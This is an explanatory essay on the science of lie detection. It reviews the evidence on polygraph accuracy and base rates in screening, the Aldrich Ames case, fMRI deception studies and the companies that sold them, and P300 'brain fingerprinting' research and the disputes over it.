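In 1999 the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, began a polygraph programme for about 1,300 employees in sensitive jobs. A year later it extended the programme to several thousand more. The National Research Council then reviewed the scientific evidence on the polygraph, particularly its use in screening.

It found 57 studies good enough for estimating accuracy. Fifty were laboratory studies, with 3,099 examinations of 52 groups of people, and the other seven covered a total of 582 tests from real investigations. The median AUC was 0.86 in the laboratory groups and 0.89 in the real cases, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The middle half of the results lay between 0.81 and 0.91.

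Vicianova reports this range as a "reliability" of 81% to 91%, a common misreading of AUC. A test with an AUC of 0.86 is right about 78% of the time, not 86%, if the scores of liars and truth-tellers follow bell curves of equal width and the threshold makes both kinds of error equally common.

The results also varied widely. Among studies in which about 10% of truthful people failed the test, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100%. Accuracy was no higher in more recent studies than in older ones.

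The National Research Council thought even the median figures were too high. Most of the relevant studies fell below the standard that US science agencies normally require for funding. Medical tests usually perform worse in everyday practice than in their first trials, because those trials use clear-cut cases and expert staff. Polygraph experiments share these advantages. In the studies of real cases, examiners often knew the other evidence before the test, and the test sometimes affected how the case turned out.

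The Council nevertheless concluded that a polygraph test about a specific incident can distinguish lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection" when the people tested have no training in countermeasures. This supports the defenders' claim that the polygraph detects something useful, but it does not justify verdicts as confident as those of the examiner with 20,000 tests.

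The Council found almost no direct evidence about screening. One flawed field study dealt with testing job applicants, and four of the laboratory studies simulated screening by following a mock crime with general questions. Real screening is harder because the examiner does not know what the person might have done. Daniel knows whether he took the $800, but an employee asked whether she has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person may not know whether a vague remark to her husband counts. Two people who have committed the same minor breach may therefore react differently. Agencies that test applicants also have to assume that past behaviour, such as drug use, predicts something as different as spying, and the Council found no plausible theory connecting the two.

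*A Comparative Analysis of Polygraph with other Screening and Diagnostic Tools* (Crewson, 2003), also published in the American Polygraph Association's journal, indicates how much accuracy might suffer. The review put the sensitivity of polygraph screening in the field at 59%, compared with 79% for medical screening tests.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

To show how a low base rate affects screening, the National Research Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, taking a test with an AUC of 0.90. The council considered such a test more accurate than polygraphs are in practice.

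Suppose the agency wants to catch 80% of the spies. It then has to set a threshold at which about 16% of honest employees also fail. The test catches eight of the ten spies, but it also flags 1,598 of the 9,990 others. With the formula given earlier, the chance that someone who fails is a spy is:

**(0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.999) ≈ 0.005**

In other words, about 1 in 200 of those who fail are spies.

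The agency could instead set the threshold so that only about 0.4% of honest employees fail. The test would then flag only 39 of them, but it would catch just two of the spies:

**(0.2 × 0.001) / (0.2 × 0.001 + 0.0039 × 0.999) ≈ 0.049**

At the second threshold, about 1 in 20 of the people who fail are spies, but eight spies pass. The Council called this threshold "friendly" and the first one "suspicious".

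| | Spies | Honest employees | Chance that a person with this result is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail, suspicious threshold | 8 | 1,598 | 1 in 201 |
| Pass, suspicious threshold | 2 | 8,392 | 1 in 4,197 |
| Fail, friendly threshold | 2 | 39 | 1 in 21 |
| Pass, friendly threshold | 8 | 9,951 | 1 in 1,245 |

With the friendly threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but declaring everyone honest would be correct for 99.9%. Passing the test also lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only slightly, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,245.

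The same test would be useful to a detective. If 10,000 criminal suspects took it and half were guilty, the suspicious threshold would flag 4,000 guilty people and about 800 innocent ones, so 83% of those who failed would be guilty. In both groups, a failed test multiplies the odds of guilt by five (0.8 / 0.16). A suspect's odds of guilt would rise from 1:1 to 5:1, while an employee's odds of being a spy would rise from 1:999 to about 1:200.

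Doctors also screen people with imperfect tests, but the National Research Council noted that doctors usually have a more accurate test for those who fail. No such test exists for spies, so an agency that used the suspicious threshold would have to investigate about 1,600 people or interrupt their careers. The Council said that agencies that did use the polygraph for screening should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further and should not discipline or dismiss anyone because of it.

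In practice, agencies seem to have chosen friendly thresholds, under which few people fail. The National Research Council reports that of 8,784 people who took counterintelligence tests at the US Department of Defense, only 290, or 3%, reacted significantly or revealed something of substance. After the arrest of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had spied for about 15 years, the FBI tested about 700 of its staff and resolved more than 99% of the results. The Council thought Hanssen would probably have passed three such tests during his years of spying, even without trying to cheat.

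### Deterrence and admissions

A polygraph programme can be useful even if the test rarely catches anyone. Some people confess when they expect the machine to expose them, and others may avoid spying or applying for the job because they know they will be tested. This is probably the best argument for screening, and the base-rate calculation does not refute it.

The National Research Council accepted that polygraph programmes probably have some of these benefits. But it pointed out that the benefits come from people's belief in the machine and would exist even if it did not work. It said there was no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is real. There are many anecdotes about confessions, but the Council found hardly any research on whether polygraph programmes deter people from spying.

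The more accurate employees think the polygraph is, the better it should deter them, but the same belief can do harm among the officials who run security programmes. These officials also hear claims that the test is accurate, and the Council found that many of them regarded anyone who passed as cleared. They might then pay less attention to other warning signs.

### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and passed two polygraph tests while doing so. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 1994 report on the case, he had to take the first in May 1986, as a routine test before a posting to Rome. He had not taken one in ten years, and he later recalled being "very anxious and tremendously worried."

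Ames reacted consistently when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had ever "pitched" him, meaning tried to recruit him. When the examiner raised this, Ames said that the subject made him nervous because the Soviets were "out there somewhere." He added that his work involved recruiting agents, that a defector might have told the Soviets about him, and that they might approach him in Rome. The examiner accepted these explanations, repeated the questions, judged Ames truthful and described him as "bright [and] direct." The FBI reviewed the charts in 1993 and concluded that nobody had resolved his reaction to the recruitment question. It also saw significant signs of deception when the examiner asked about revealing classified material.

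By his second test, in 1991, Ames had bought a $540,000 house with cash. The CIA Inspector General found that a background investigation had raised questions about his spending, but that nobody had told the polygraph examiners. Ames passed again. According to a Washington Post account of a draft of the Inspector General's report, relayed in Deseret News' *Warnings on Ames ignored, report says*, he passed both tests despite indications that he had lied about money.

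The FBI was reading the charts of a man it already suspected, which makes signs of deception easier to see. In 1986 the examiner had only a reaction and a reasonable explanation for it. A defender of the polygraph could still say that the machine worked and the examiner dismissed the result. The Inspector General, too, partly blamed a decline in the CIA's polygraph programme, which had come to value quantity over quality. But many loyal officers who worked against the Soviets could have given the same explanation. If the CIA had refused to accept it from any of them, it would have faced the problem of the suspicious threshold. The National Research Council cites a report that the CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, some of which left officers effectively suspended for years and badly damaged morale.

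Investigators eventually identified Ames after they noticed in 1992 that his bank deposits coincided with his meetings with a Soviet official, and found a note to the Russians in his household waste in 1993. The case also provides some of the best evidence that polygraph testing deters spying. Ames said that he might not have decided to spy in April 1985 if he had known that he would face a polygraph test the following year. He had a motive to make his story interesting, but the remark is plausible, and it suggests that the prospect of a test may improve security more than the test itself.

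### Leak inquiries and other current uses

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 sharply limited American employers' use of polygraphs, largely because of doubts about screening. Government security agencies kept using them, and in 2003 the National Research Council counted 11 federal agencies that screened employees this way. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Limits of the Polygraph* warns that the test has since spread to uses with even less scientific support than its traditional role in criminal cases.

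In the summer of 2026, the Pentagon used polygraphs to look for the source of a leak about US weapons stockpiles. According to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026), several dozen people took the tests, including some of the highest-ranking officers in the US military. Such tests are routine for senior officials, but officials said testing so many at once was extremely rare. Two of the network's sources said nobody failed the questions about leaking to the media. Loving (2026) reports in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* that the Pentagon tested about 50 members of the Joint Staff, which works for the country's most senior military officers.

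A leak inquiry is easier than routine screening because the examiner can ask about a particular event and only a few people had access to the information. Suppose that one of 50 people was the leaker. With the Council's optimistic test and its suspicious threshold, the leaker would have an 80% chance of failing, and about eight innocent people would be expected to fail too. It would be extraordinary for all 50 to pass. If the Pentagon's tests really produced no failures, its examiners probably used a much friendlier threshold or, as with Ames, accepted people's explanations for their reactions. At the Council's friendly threshold, a leaker would have an 80% chance of passing. The reported results are therefore weak evidence that the leaker was not among those tested.

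The Pentagon may have hoped its polygraph tests would do more than catch the leaker. Schneid (2026), in *What the Pentagon's Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed*, describes the tests as a sign of how far the department will go to stop leaks, and other officials may well have taken them as a warning. O'Neill (2026), who spent 27 years at the CIA, calls the tests "more theater than fact" in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* and is wary of the certainty they can seem to offer.

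Ben-Shakhar reported in 2012 that Japan was the only country where the concealed information test was the standard polygraph method. That test avoids much of the problem of truthful people failing because they are frightened, but it would have been difficult to use at the Pentagon, because everyone with access to the stockpile figures would have recognised them. Investigators would have needed a detail that only the leaker knew, such as where he met the reporter.

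## The case for lie detection by brain scan

An honest person can fail a polygraph test out of fear, so supporters of fMRI lie detection want to measure the brain instead. In *Replication of Functional MRI Detection of Deception*, Kozel, Laken and colleagues (2009) argue that researchers should look for deception in the brain, where lies originate. Daniel Langleben, a psychiatrist at the University of Pennsylvania, turned to fMRI for much the same reason. In *Telling the truth from lie in individual subjects with fast event-related fMRI*, Langleben, Loughead and colleagues (2005) write that deception is a mental act and that the polygraph picks up only its effects on the rest of the body.

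Brain scans can detect lies only if lying looks different from honesty in the brain. In theory it does, because holding back the truth takes effort. A 2024 review, *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection*, still explains the method by this conflict between the truth and the lie. If the theory is right, a scan has an important advantage over the polygraph because, as Simpson (2008) points out in *Functional MRI Lie Detection*, nervousness alone should not make an innocent person appear to be lying.

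Experiments that interfere with the brain give the theory some support. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* (Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen, 2013) describes two. In one, stimulating the frontal lobe through the skull slowed people down when they gave false answers. In the other, stimulating a neighbouring area made them better at lying. A scan can only show that a region is active while someone lies, whereas these experiments suggest that parts of the frontal lobe help to produce the lie. The same tissue may also do other work.

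### From blood oxygen to a verdict

When neurons in part of the brain become more active, more blood flows there, and within a second or two the local blood's oxygen level changes. This slightly alters the magnetic signal the scanner receives. The signal has no fixed scale, so researchers can't interpret a single reading on its own and have to compare two conditions. In most studies of lying, they subtract the signal during true answers from the signal during false ones. The result, called the lie-minus-truth contrast, is a map of the places that were more active during the lies.

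Most published maps of brain activity average the results from a group of people. Kozel's team developed a method for testing individuals, in which participants take a ring or a watch in a mock theft and then deny taking either.

In the scanner, a question appears every six seconds, 160 times in all. Some questions are about the ring, the watch or minor misdeeds. The rest are neutral questions with obvious answers, such as "Do you live in the United States?" The scanner takes a picture of the whole brain about every two seconds, nearly 500 in total. Each picture consists of blocks called voxels, roughly 3 millimetres across.

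Software then corrects the pictures for head movement, fits them to a standard brain and smooths them. For each voxel, it tests whether the signal was higher during the ring questions than during the neutral ones, and does the same for the watch questions. It counts the voxels that pass in three regions, two in the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain and one in the anterior cingulate, which lies deeper, between the two halves. The researchers chose these regions because they had been more active during lies in an earlier group of volunteers. If 400 voxels pass for the ring and 250 for the watch, the verdict is that the participant lied about the ring and therefore stole it. Only locating a landmark on the brain image needs human judgement, so the result depends much less on an examiner's opinion than in a polygraph test.

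### The ring and the watch

Kozel's group built the method in 2005 from scans of 30 people in Charleston, South Carolina. It identified the stolen object for 93% of them, but a method should do well on the data used to design it. In a better test, on a second group of 31 people, it was right about 28 (90%). The researchers then moved to Dallas, used a different scanner and got 25 out of 29 right (86%).

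This is probably the best evidence for fMRI lie detection. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen note that brain-imaging laboratories rarely repeat an experiment exactly, but here a method fixed in advance worked on new people in another city. The participants also had some reason to try to beat the test, because the researchers promised them an extra $50 if an investigator could not tell when they were lying. After the first study, 60% of its participants said they had thought the theft was real.

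But guessing would give the right answer half the time, and with only 29 people, the true accuracy in Dallas could plausibly be between 68% and 96%. The method also always identifies one of the two objects as the one taken, so it cannot clear someone who took neither.

Laken's company, Cephos, licensed the method and had to solve this problem before it could sell tests to people accused of real crimes. According to Simpson, Kozel's group suggested that a client first take the ring-or-watch test as a trial run. If the scan distinguished his lies from his true answers, the examiners would scan him again about the real accusation.

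The closest thing to a test of that plan is the mock sabotage study, in which the scans flagged every guilty participant and 67% of the innocent ones. The researchers scanned 57 people, but these figures come only from the 25 whom the ring-or-watch test had classified correctly. The scans therefore flagged most of the innocent participants even with the plan's safeguard in place.

Kozel and colleagues suggest that the method had less power to detect differences because, to save time, they had dropped the questions about minor misdeeds from both tests. Accuracy on the ring-or-watch test also fell, to about 70%. They note that participants took that test after the one about sabotage, when they may have been tired, and weren't offered money to fool the researchers. All of this could have lowered accuracy, but a loss of power would normally cause a test to miss some guilty people too, and the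 sabotage test missed none. Questions about the crime may have produced extra brain activity in everyone who answered them.

With 25 people, the percentages are rough. If they are anywhere near right, though, the test is useless for screening.

### The playing cards

Kozel's method pools a participant's answers to all the questions about each object. Langleben's group attempted the harder task of classifying single answers. An investigator would prefer this, since a suspect may lie about one thing and tell the truth about the next.

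Each participant, a male undergraduate, received an envelope containing the five of clubs, the seven of spades and $20. One researcher told him to admit having one of the cards and deny having the other, and said he could keep the money only if he concealed which card he had lied about. A second researcher then told him to answer every question as truthfully as possible. In the scanner he saw a long series of cards and pressed "yes" or "no" to say whether he had each one.

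The researchers measured how much the signal changed in 19 brain regions during each answer. They then used logistic regression, which gives the change in each region a weight and combines the weighted changes into a probability that the answer is a lie. The final model classified 78% of the answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.85. On four more people, it correctly classified 76.5% of answers, including 69% of the lies and 84% of the truths.

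Davatzikos and colleagues analysed the same 22 people with a more flexible machine-learning method, which could use patterns across the brain. *Classifying spatial patterns of brain activity with machine learning methods* (2005) reports that it correctly classified 99% of the lies and truths in the full dataset, and 88% for people whose scans the researchers had left out of the training. The 88% figure is the relevant one, because a classifier can learn the quirks of the individual brains it is trained on.

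Both results have the same flaw. Each participant saw 240 cards, not counting the blank card backs between them, and the correct response was "yes" for only 24, when he truthfully acknowledged the card he admitted having. When he lied, he pressed "no", as he did for nearly every other card. Farah and colleagues point out that the classifiers may therefore have detected the difference between a frequent and an infrequent button press. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use their right or left hand, but that does not balance how often they pressed each button. A better algorithm cannot fix the problem either, because the difference between lying and telling the truth always coincides with the difference in button frequency.

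Other results from the experiment suggest that this is a serious concern. Participants took 806 milliseconds on average to tell the truth about their card and 717 to lie about the other one. At the researchers' chosen threshold, no part of the brain was significantly more active during the lies than during these truths, but several large areas were more active during the truths. One of these areas, in the left parietal lobe, was the best single region for telling the lies from the truths. In Kozel's Dallas experiment, by contrast, many regions were more active during lies and none during truths, as the effort theory predicts.

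Langleben and colleagues acknowledged this. They had added the second card because, in earlier work, the card that people lied about had been more noticeable than the cards they told the truth about. They thought they had made the true card more noticeable instead, and half of the participants said they had concentrated on it. They concluded that telling the truth is not always the brain's routine response. They also believed that 78% was a low estimate, because a realistic lie with more at stake might produce a stronger signal. That is possible, but nobody can tell how much of the 78% comes from lying until someone removes the flaw.

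### Regions that recur

If lying uses particular parts of the brain, different laboratories should find activity in the same places. Kozel and colleagues reported that four areas on the right side, three in the frontal lobe and one in the cingulate, were active during lying in five separate groups of participants, all from the team's own studies.

Farah and colleagues tested the idea across 23 fMRI studies of healthy young adults, which contained 28 comparisons of lies with truths. These comparisons produced 321 foci, or reported points of peak activity. The researchers placed all the foci on a standard brain and calculated where they overlapped more than chance would explain.

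They found several such areas. These included, on both sides of the brain, the upper and lower outer parts of the prefrontal cortex, the lower parietal lobe and the front of the insula, a fold of cortex hidden beneath the temples. Another area was on the inner surface of the upper frontal lobe. These results would be hard to explain if the individual studies had found only noise. They are good evidence that giving false answers on instruction tends to change brain activity in a repeatable way, whether people are lying about cards, thefts or their own past.

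However, no area was active in all, or even nearly all, of the studies. Some of this variation may come from differences in tasks, magnet strength, number of participants and statistical thresholds. A small study can easily miss a real effect. But a lie detector has to work on one person at a time, and an area missing from group averages will be missing from many individuals.

Relatively few studies had tried to classify individuals. In those that pooled each person's answers, accuracy ranged from 69% to 100%. Farah and colleagues called this promising, but warned that most of the experiments had not separated lying from the attention and memory that accompanied it.

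### No Lie MRI and Cephos

Companies began selling the method long before that meta-analysis. Simpson dates the launch of both No Lie MRI and Cephos to 2006. No Lie MRI, based near San Diego, used the machine-learning method from the card experiment. That August, Haddock (2006) reported in *Lies Wide Open* that the company was about to start offering scans to clients in California. Cephos, in Massachusetts, used Kozel's method.

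Laken predicted that fMRI would transform the judicial system as DNA analysis had, according to MUSC's *Scientists*, a press release from the Medical University of South Carolina, where Kozel's group had developed its method. Robert Shapiro, a well-known criminal defence lawyer, was an adviser to Cephos. No Lie MRI advertised 90% accuracy and promised 99% once it had finished developing the product, according to the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute.

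The 90% is a fair description of what the two laboratory methods had achieved, though only with people who had all lied about something.

Joel Huizenga, No Lie MRI's chief executive, went further in IEEE Spectrum's *MRI Lie Detectors*, saying it made no difference how big the lie was, whether the liar felt guilty or whether he had memorised his story. Evidence already contradicted the claim about memorised stories. Simpson cites an experiment in which lies rehearsed for only minutes produced a different pattern of brain activity from spontaneous ones. Nobody knew how weeks of practice would affect the results. Later work found that simple mental tricks could sharply reduce a scan's accuracy.

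Employers were another potential market. No Lie MRI used the scientific argument for fMRI, that it measures the brain directly, to claim that its scans fell outside the Employee Polygraph Protection Act. The company maintained that the Act covered only machines that measure the body's stress responses. This reading was doubtful because the Act's definition of a lie detector includes "any other similar device" used to judge a person's honesty. No court had ruled on the question when Simpson wrote in 2008.

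The companies did not get the breakthrough they wanted in court. Laken testified for the defence in a federal fraud case in 2010, but the attempt failed, as the title of Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability* indicates. Both firms were still advertising in 2013. MapQuest's *Cephos LLC*, an undated business listing, still mentions brain-based lie detection but says that the company now provides DNA evidence to lawyers in civil and criminal cases. It is less clear what became of No Lie MRI.

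### A scanner against a polygraph

The companies said that fMRI was more accurate than the polygraph, but they were comparing results from different experiments. A group led by Langleben tested both methods on the same people in a study published in 2016, which No Lie MRI helped to fund.

Twenty-eight volunteers each secretly wrote down a number from 3 to 8. They then had a polygraph session and an fMRI session, two hours apart, in an order that varied between participants. In both sessions, they denied choosing each number they were asked about, so they lied only about the number they had written down. The polygraph examiner went through the numbers from 1 to 9 at least three times. In the scanner, each number came up five times. Nobody who ran the sessions or read the results knew which numbers the volunteers had chosen.

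Three polygraph examiners, each with at least 20 years' experience, studied the charts and picked the number each person was most likely to be hiding. Three neuroscientists did the same with the scans, using coloured maps that compared the brain's response to each possible number with its response to the others. They knew fMRI well but had never worked on deception. Their only training was a 15-minute session and a picture of the pattern that earlier studies had found.

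A guess would be right one time in six, or for about five people out of 28. Both methods did far better:

| Hidden numbers found, out of 28 | fMRI | Polygraph |
|---|---|---|
| By each of the three experts | 24, 25, 24 | 19, 20, 20 |
| By at least two of the three | 24 | 20 |
| By all three | 23 | 17 |

Newcomers reading brain scans did better than veteran polygraph examiners. If fifteen minutes is enough to learn the pattern, it must be fairly plain in most people's scans, which counts in favour of fMRI.

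The size of the advantage is less certain. By majority verdict, fMRI found the number for seven people whom the polygraph missed, and the polygraph found it for three whom fMRI missed. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three. The researchers reported a highly significant difference, but their analysis counted each expert's verdict separately, and experts who read the same scan tend to make the same mistake. For example, all three neuroscientists chose 6 for one participant who was hiding a 7.

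The conditions may also have favoured the scanner, because the volunteers had no reason to fear being caught. The researchers acknowledged this, but thought fMRI might cope better with fear, because fear has its own recognisable pattern in the brain.

The researchers were especially hopeful about combining the methods, and suggested that a combination might eventually be accurate enough for criminal proceedings. In 17 cases, the majority of the polygraph examiners and the majority of the neuroscientists chose the same number, and that number was always correct. With six numbers to choose from, two wrong answers will usually differ, so agreement is a strong sign that both are right. Agreement would be weaker evidence in a criminal case, where the only possible verdicts are lying and truthful, because two methods that are both wrong about a suspect will always agree.

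The experiment also had no honest participants. Everyone was hiding a number, and the experts only had to identify it. The neuroscientists' reported average specificity of 97% is the share of numbers not being hidden that they correctly ruled out, not the share of innocent people they cleared. Picking numbers at random would give 83%. The results therefore support fMRI as a way of finding which of several items a person is concealing, but do not show whether it can identify someone who is concealing nothing.

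The volunteers also did not have to lie for their number to stand out, because each had chosen it, written it down and carried it around. That would be a drawback in a lie detector, but an investigator could use it to find out what a suspect recognises. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* suggests showing suspects a picture of the crime scene during a scan and looking for signs that they have been there.

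## The case for detecting concealed knowledge from brainwaves

Testers can use EEG to look for recognition without a scanner. The suspect wears a few sensors on the scalp and reads words on a screen, while the tester checks for a P300, the brain's response to a rare and meaningful stimulus. Rosenfeld (2019), in *P300 in detecting concealed information and deception*, describes an early experiment by his laboratory. Ten students each pretended to steal one of ten small items, such as a wristwatch or a $10 bill, from a lunch box, then denied recognising it. In nine of them, only the name of the stolen item evoked a P300.

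Later work supports that result. A 2014 meta-analysis that Rosenfeld cites found an average effect (*d*) of 1.89 for concealed information tests using the P300 and 1.55 for those using skin conductance. If these effects measure the difference between people with and without the knowledge, they correspond to AUCs of about 0.91 and 0.86, under the same bell-curve assumption.

### Why a recognised detail stands out

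The P300 is a brief positive swing in voltage, strongest over the top of the head towards the back. Researchers usually evoke it by presenting a rare event among many events of another kind. In the 1970s and 1980s, members of Emanuel Donchin's laboratory noticed that even a frequent event could evoke a P300 if it meant something to the participant. According to *A comment on Farwell (2012)* (Meijer, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues, 2012), this observation eventually led to one of the first P300 tests for concealed knowledge.

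Suppose a robber used a kitchen knife. Someone who knows nothing about the robbery sees a list of a kitchen knife, a claw hammer, pepper spray and other weapons as a single group. The robber sees two groups, the weapon from the robbery, which comes up rarely, and all the others.

A single P300 is hard to see because the brain always produces other electrical activity. Testers therefore show each item many times and average the recordings. Activity unrelated to the item varies from one showing to the next and largely cancels out, while the response to the item remains. If the unrelated activity is random, averaging 120 recordings reduces it to about one-eleventh of its original size.

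### One test from the first word to the verdict

Afzali, Seren-Grace and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of concealed knowledge via the ERP-based technique Brain Fingerprinting*, built a test around a real robbery in New Zealand. It used three types of item:

| Type of item | Example | Showings | Who should produce a P300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Kitchen knife (a weapon used in the robbery) | 120 | Only people who know the details |
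| Irrelevant | Claw hammer, pepper spray | 480 | Nobody |
| Target | Handbag (the main item stolen) | 120 | Everyone |

Before the test, the tester tells the suspect which words are targets and that one of the other words will be the weapon, but not which one. The suspect must press one button for targets and another for everything else, so he has to read every word. The targets also show the tester what this person's P300 looks like.

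Each word appears for 0.3 seconds, and a new one follows every three seconds, so the 720 showings take at least 36 minutes. Blinking produces large voltages that can spoil a recording, so the software discards spoiled recordings and shows those words again.

The tester now has three average curves, one for each type of item, and there are two main ways to compare them. Rosenfeld's laboratory tests whether the critical items evoked a larger P300 than the irrelevant ones, and uses a procedure called bootstrapping to find out how far the result depends on chance. A computer draws a random sample from the critical recordings, sometimes picking the same recording more than once, and does the same with the irrelevant recordings. It averages each sample, notes which P300 is larger and repeats the process, typically 100 times. If the critical items produce the larger P300 at least 90 times, the laboratory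 concludes that the suspect recognises them. For people who do not recognise them, this should happen about 50 times on average, but roughly one in ten of these people will reach 90 by chance.

The other method, which its inventor Lawrence Farwell calls brain fingerprinting, tests whether the curve for the critical items is more like the curve for the targets or the curve for the irrelevant items. The computer again repeats the comparison on random samples. The verdict is "information present" if the critical curve is closer to the target curve at least 90% of the time, "information absent" if it is closer 30% of the time or less, and indeterminate otherwise.

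Rosenfeld's rule normally clears everyone who scores below 90%. Farwell objects that it can clear someone whose recordings suggest knowledge, and that innocent people's scores average no better than chance. The first objection is fair, but the second is weak, because someone who sees no difference between the items should score around 50%.

### Recognition as evidence

Farwell and Rosenfeld agree that these tests detect recognition, not lying. Farwell's rules forbid the tester to give an opinion on whether the suspect is lying or committed the crime.

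The method's main strength is that it aims only to detect concealed knowledge. Like other concealed information tests, it should not fail an innocent suspect merely because the accusation frightens him. It also does not depend on the theory that lying takes more effort than honesty. Rosenfeld reports that changing people's motivation in the laboratory did not affect the P300, although it does affect skin conductance. He thinks the P300 is less likely to change under the pressure of a real case, but says researchers still need to confirm this.

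The method also shares the main weakness of those tests, which is that an innocent suspect may have learned the details, for instance from a detective during questioning. Witnesses are a harder problem, because a shopkeeper threatened with the knife will recognise it too.

A guilty person may also have forgotten the details or never noticed them. Rosenfeld (2005), in *Brain Fingerprinting*, points out that many criminals are drunk, drugged or highly agitated at the time. In one of his group's studies, a P300 test identified only 40% of people who had picked up details incidentally. Another group showed participants a video of a theft and tested whether the thief's face evoked a P300. It did so in 79% of them immediately afterwards and 83% an hour later, but only 58% after a week.

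The absence of a P300 is weak evidence of innocence, particularly in old cases. Farwell tested Terry Harrington, for example, more than 20 years after the murder for which an Iowa court had convicted him.

### From 48 tests to "100% accuracy"

Farwell and Donchin published the first brain fingerprinting results in 1991. In the main experiment, 20 volunteers took part in one of two mock spying operations, which involved handing over a briefcase. The next day, each took one test about their own operation and one about the other. In a second experiment, four people took a test about a minor offence of their own, such as underage drinking, and another about someone else's.

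| 1991 experiment | Tests of people with the knowledge | Tests of people without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mock spying | 18 correct, 2 indeterminate | 17 correct, 3 indeterminate |
| Minor offences | 4 correct | 3 correct, 1 indeterminate |

Of the 48 tests, 42 (87.5%) gave the correct verdict, six gave no verdict and none gave a wrong one. However, the volunteers had rehearsed the critical items more than most real suspects will have. The experimenters trained the mock spies before the test until they knew every detail of their operation. The offenders had already admitted what they did and had probably gone over it with parents and university officials.

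Farwell left academia, founded a company and advertised the method as having a record of "100% accuracy". The fullest evidence for this claim comes from Farwell, Richardson and Richardson (2012), in *Brain fingerprinting field studies comparing P300-MERMER and P300 brainwave responses*. They report four studies, which used words and phrases from real life:

| Study | Tests of people with the knowledge | Tests of people without it |
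|---|---|---|
| Events in participants' lives, including felonies | 17 | 3 |
| Real crimes, with legal consequences or a $100,000 reward for beating the test | 9 | 5 |
| Things known to FBI agents | 17 | 4 |
| Things known to bomb experts | 19 | 2 |
| **Total** | **62** | **14** |

All 76 verdicts were correct and none was indeterminate. Some participants in the second study faced the death penalty or life in prison, which makes it more realistic than almost any other study of lie detection.

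The record is much stronger evidence that the test detects knowledge than that it clears people who lack it. Farwell argues that a test should have an error rate below 1% before anyone uses it in the field. But a test that wrongly flagged 15% of people without the knowledge would still have about a one in ten chance of correctly clearing 14 of them in a row.

Farwell and colleagues also define "correct" narrowly. They judge each verdict by whether the person knew the details, not by whether he committed the crime. In interviews afterwards, everyone in the first group could identify all the critical items. This is a reasonable way to check whether the EEG detects knowledge, but a detective also needs to know how many guilty people would remember the details, which these studies excluded by design.

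A later study by Farwell's group, *Brain fingerprinting classification concealed information test detects US Navy military medical information* (2014), had a better balance of participants. It tested 16 experts in military medicine and 14 non-experts, and again made no errors. Scoring the same recordings by the size of the P300, as Rosenfeld does, produced errors in 20% of cases. This suggests that the comparison with targets helps, at least with professional knowledge that people have used for years.

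### The dispute over brain fingerprinting

In a 2005 critique, Rosenfeld accused Farwell of selling a method that other scientists could not check. Farwell said he had discovered a larger response, the MERMER, which consists of the P300, the negative dip that follows it, and changes in brainwave frequency. But he had not published how to combine these into a score. Rosenfeld replied that his laboratory had been using the dip for years and had never achieved perfect results.

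Farwell's later data make the MERMER look less important. In the 76 tests, analysing the P300 alone gave the same verdicts as analysing it together with the dip. Adding the dip raised the median statistical confidence only from 99.6% to 99.9%.

Rosenfeld also pointed to poor results elsewhere. One American laboratory detected only 27% to 47% of people who knew the details of a mock crime, and a Japanese police study detected 48% of guilty participants.

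Meijer and colleagues criticised Farwell's work more broadly in 2012, after he published a review of it. One of these critics was Donchin, Farwell's former doctoral supervisor and co-author of the 1991 paper. The review listed 205 participants in studies with perfect accuracy, but Meijer and colleagues counted only 30 people in peer-reviewed papers. Most of the other studies had appeared only as conference abstracts or presentations, and the review listed some people more than once. The critics suggested that the MERMER was convenient for Farwell because the University of Illinois had patented the original test, and called on him to retract the review.

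Farwell replied that he had been counting tests, not people. He said that secrecy rules at agencies such as the CIA and the FBI had delayed publication. The four studies with 76 tests soon appeared in full. He rejected the suggestion about patents, saying that a new patent could not override an old one and that the university had let its patent lapse by failing to pay a fee. Publishing the studies answered much of the complaint about abstracts, but Farwell still had a financial interest in the results.

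The most important disagreement was about why the test failed in other laboratories. Farwell attributes the failures to departures from 20 standards that he drew up, on matters such as the number of items, the instructions and the scoring. Meijer and colleagues objected that these standards were one man's opinions and that the 1991 study itself had broken three of them. Farwell answered that those three improved the test but were not essential. Since he defines brain fingerprinting as a test that follows the standards, he can explain away almost any failure by finding a standard that was broken, unless his critics follow all of them.

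### The New Zealand tests

A team at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand did so, beginning with a pilot project in 2016 and 2017. According to the New Zealand Law Society's *"Brain fingerprinting" research confirms potential*, the team worked with Farwell on the pilot. The project's leader, the legal scholar Robin Palmer, discusses the need for independent verification in *Time to Take Brain-Fingerprinting Seriously*. In January 2020 the University of Canterbury (2020) announced positive results and said that Palmer hoped to work with the police to try the technology on actual suspects.

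Afzali and colleagues published good but imperfect results two years later. They first tested students on a memorable event from their own lives or from another student's. The method identified all nine students who knew the event and cleared 18 of the 19 who did not. It wrongly gave the remaining student a score of 95.3% for knowing the event, which is above even the stricter 95% threshold that Farwell recommends when a verdict could change someone's life.

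The second study tested parolees on their own or another man's crime. Three men, including the one who had committed the robbery, gave up because they could not control their blinking. Of the 12 who finished, two knew about the crime they were tested on, and the software correctly identified both. It cleared only six of the ten who did not.

The test flagged one of the other four and reached no verdict on three. The paper gives the accuracy as 91.7%, which counts those three as correct. Without them, the accuracy is eight out of nine, or 89%.

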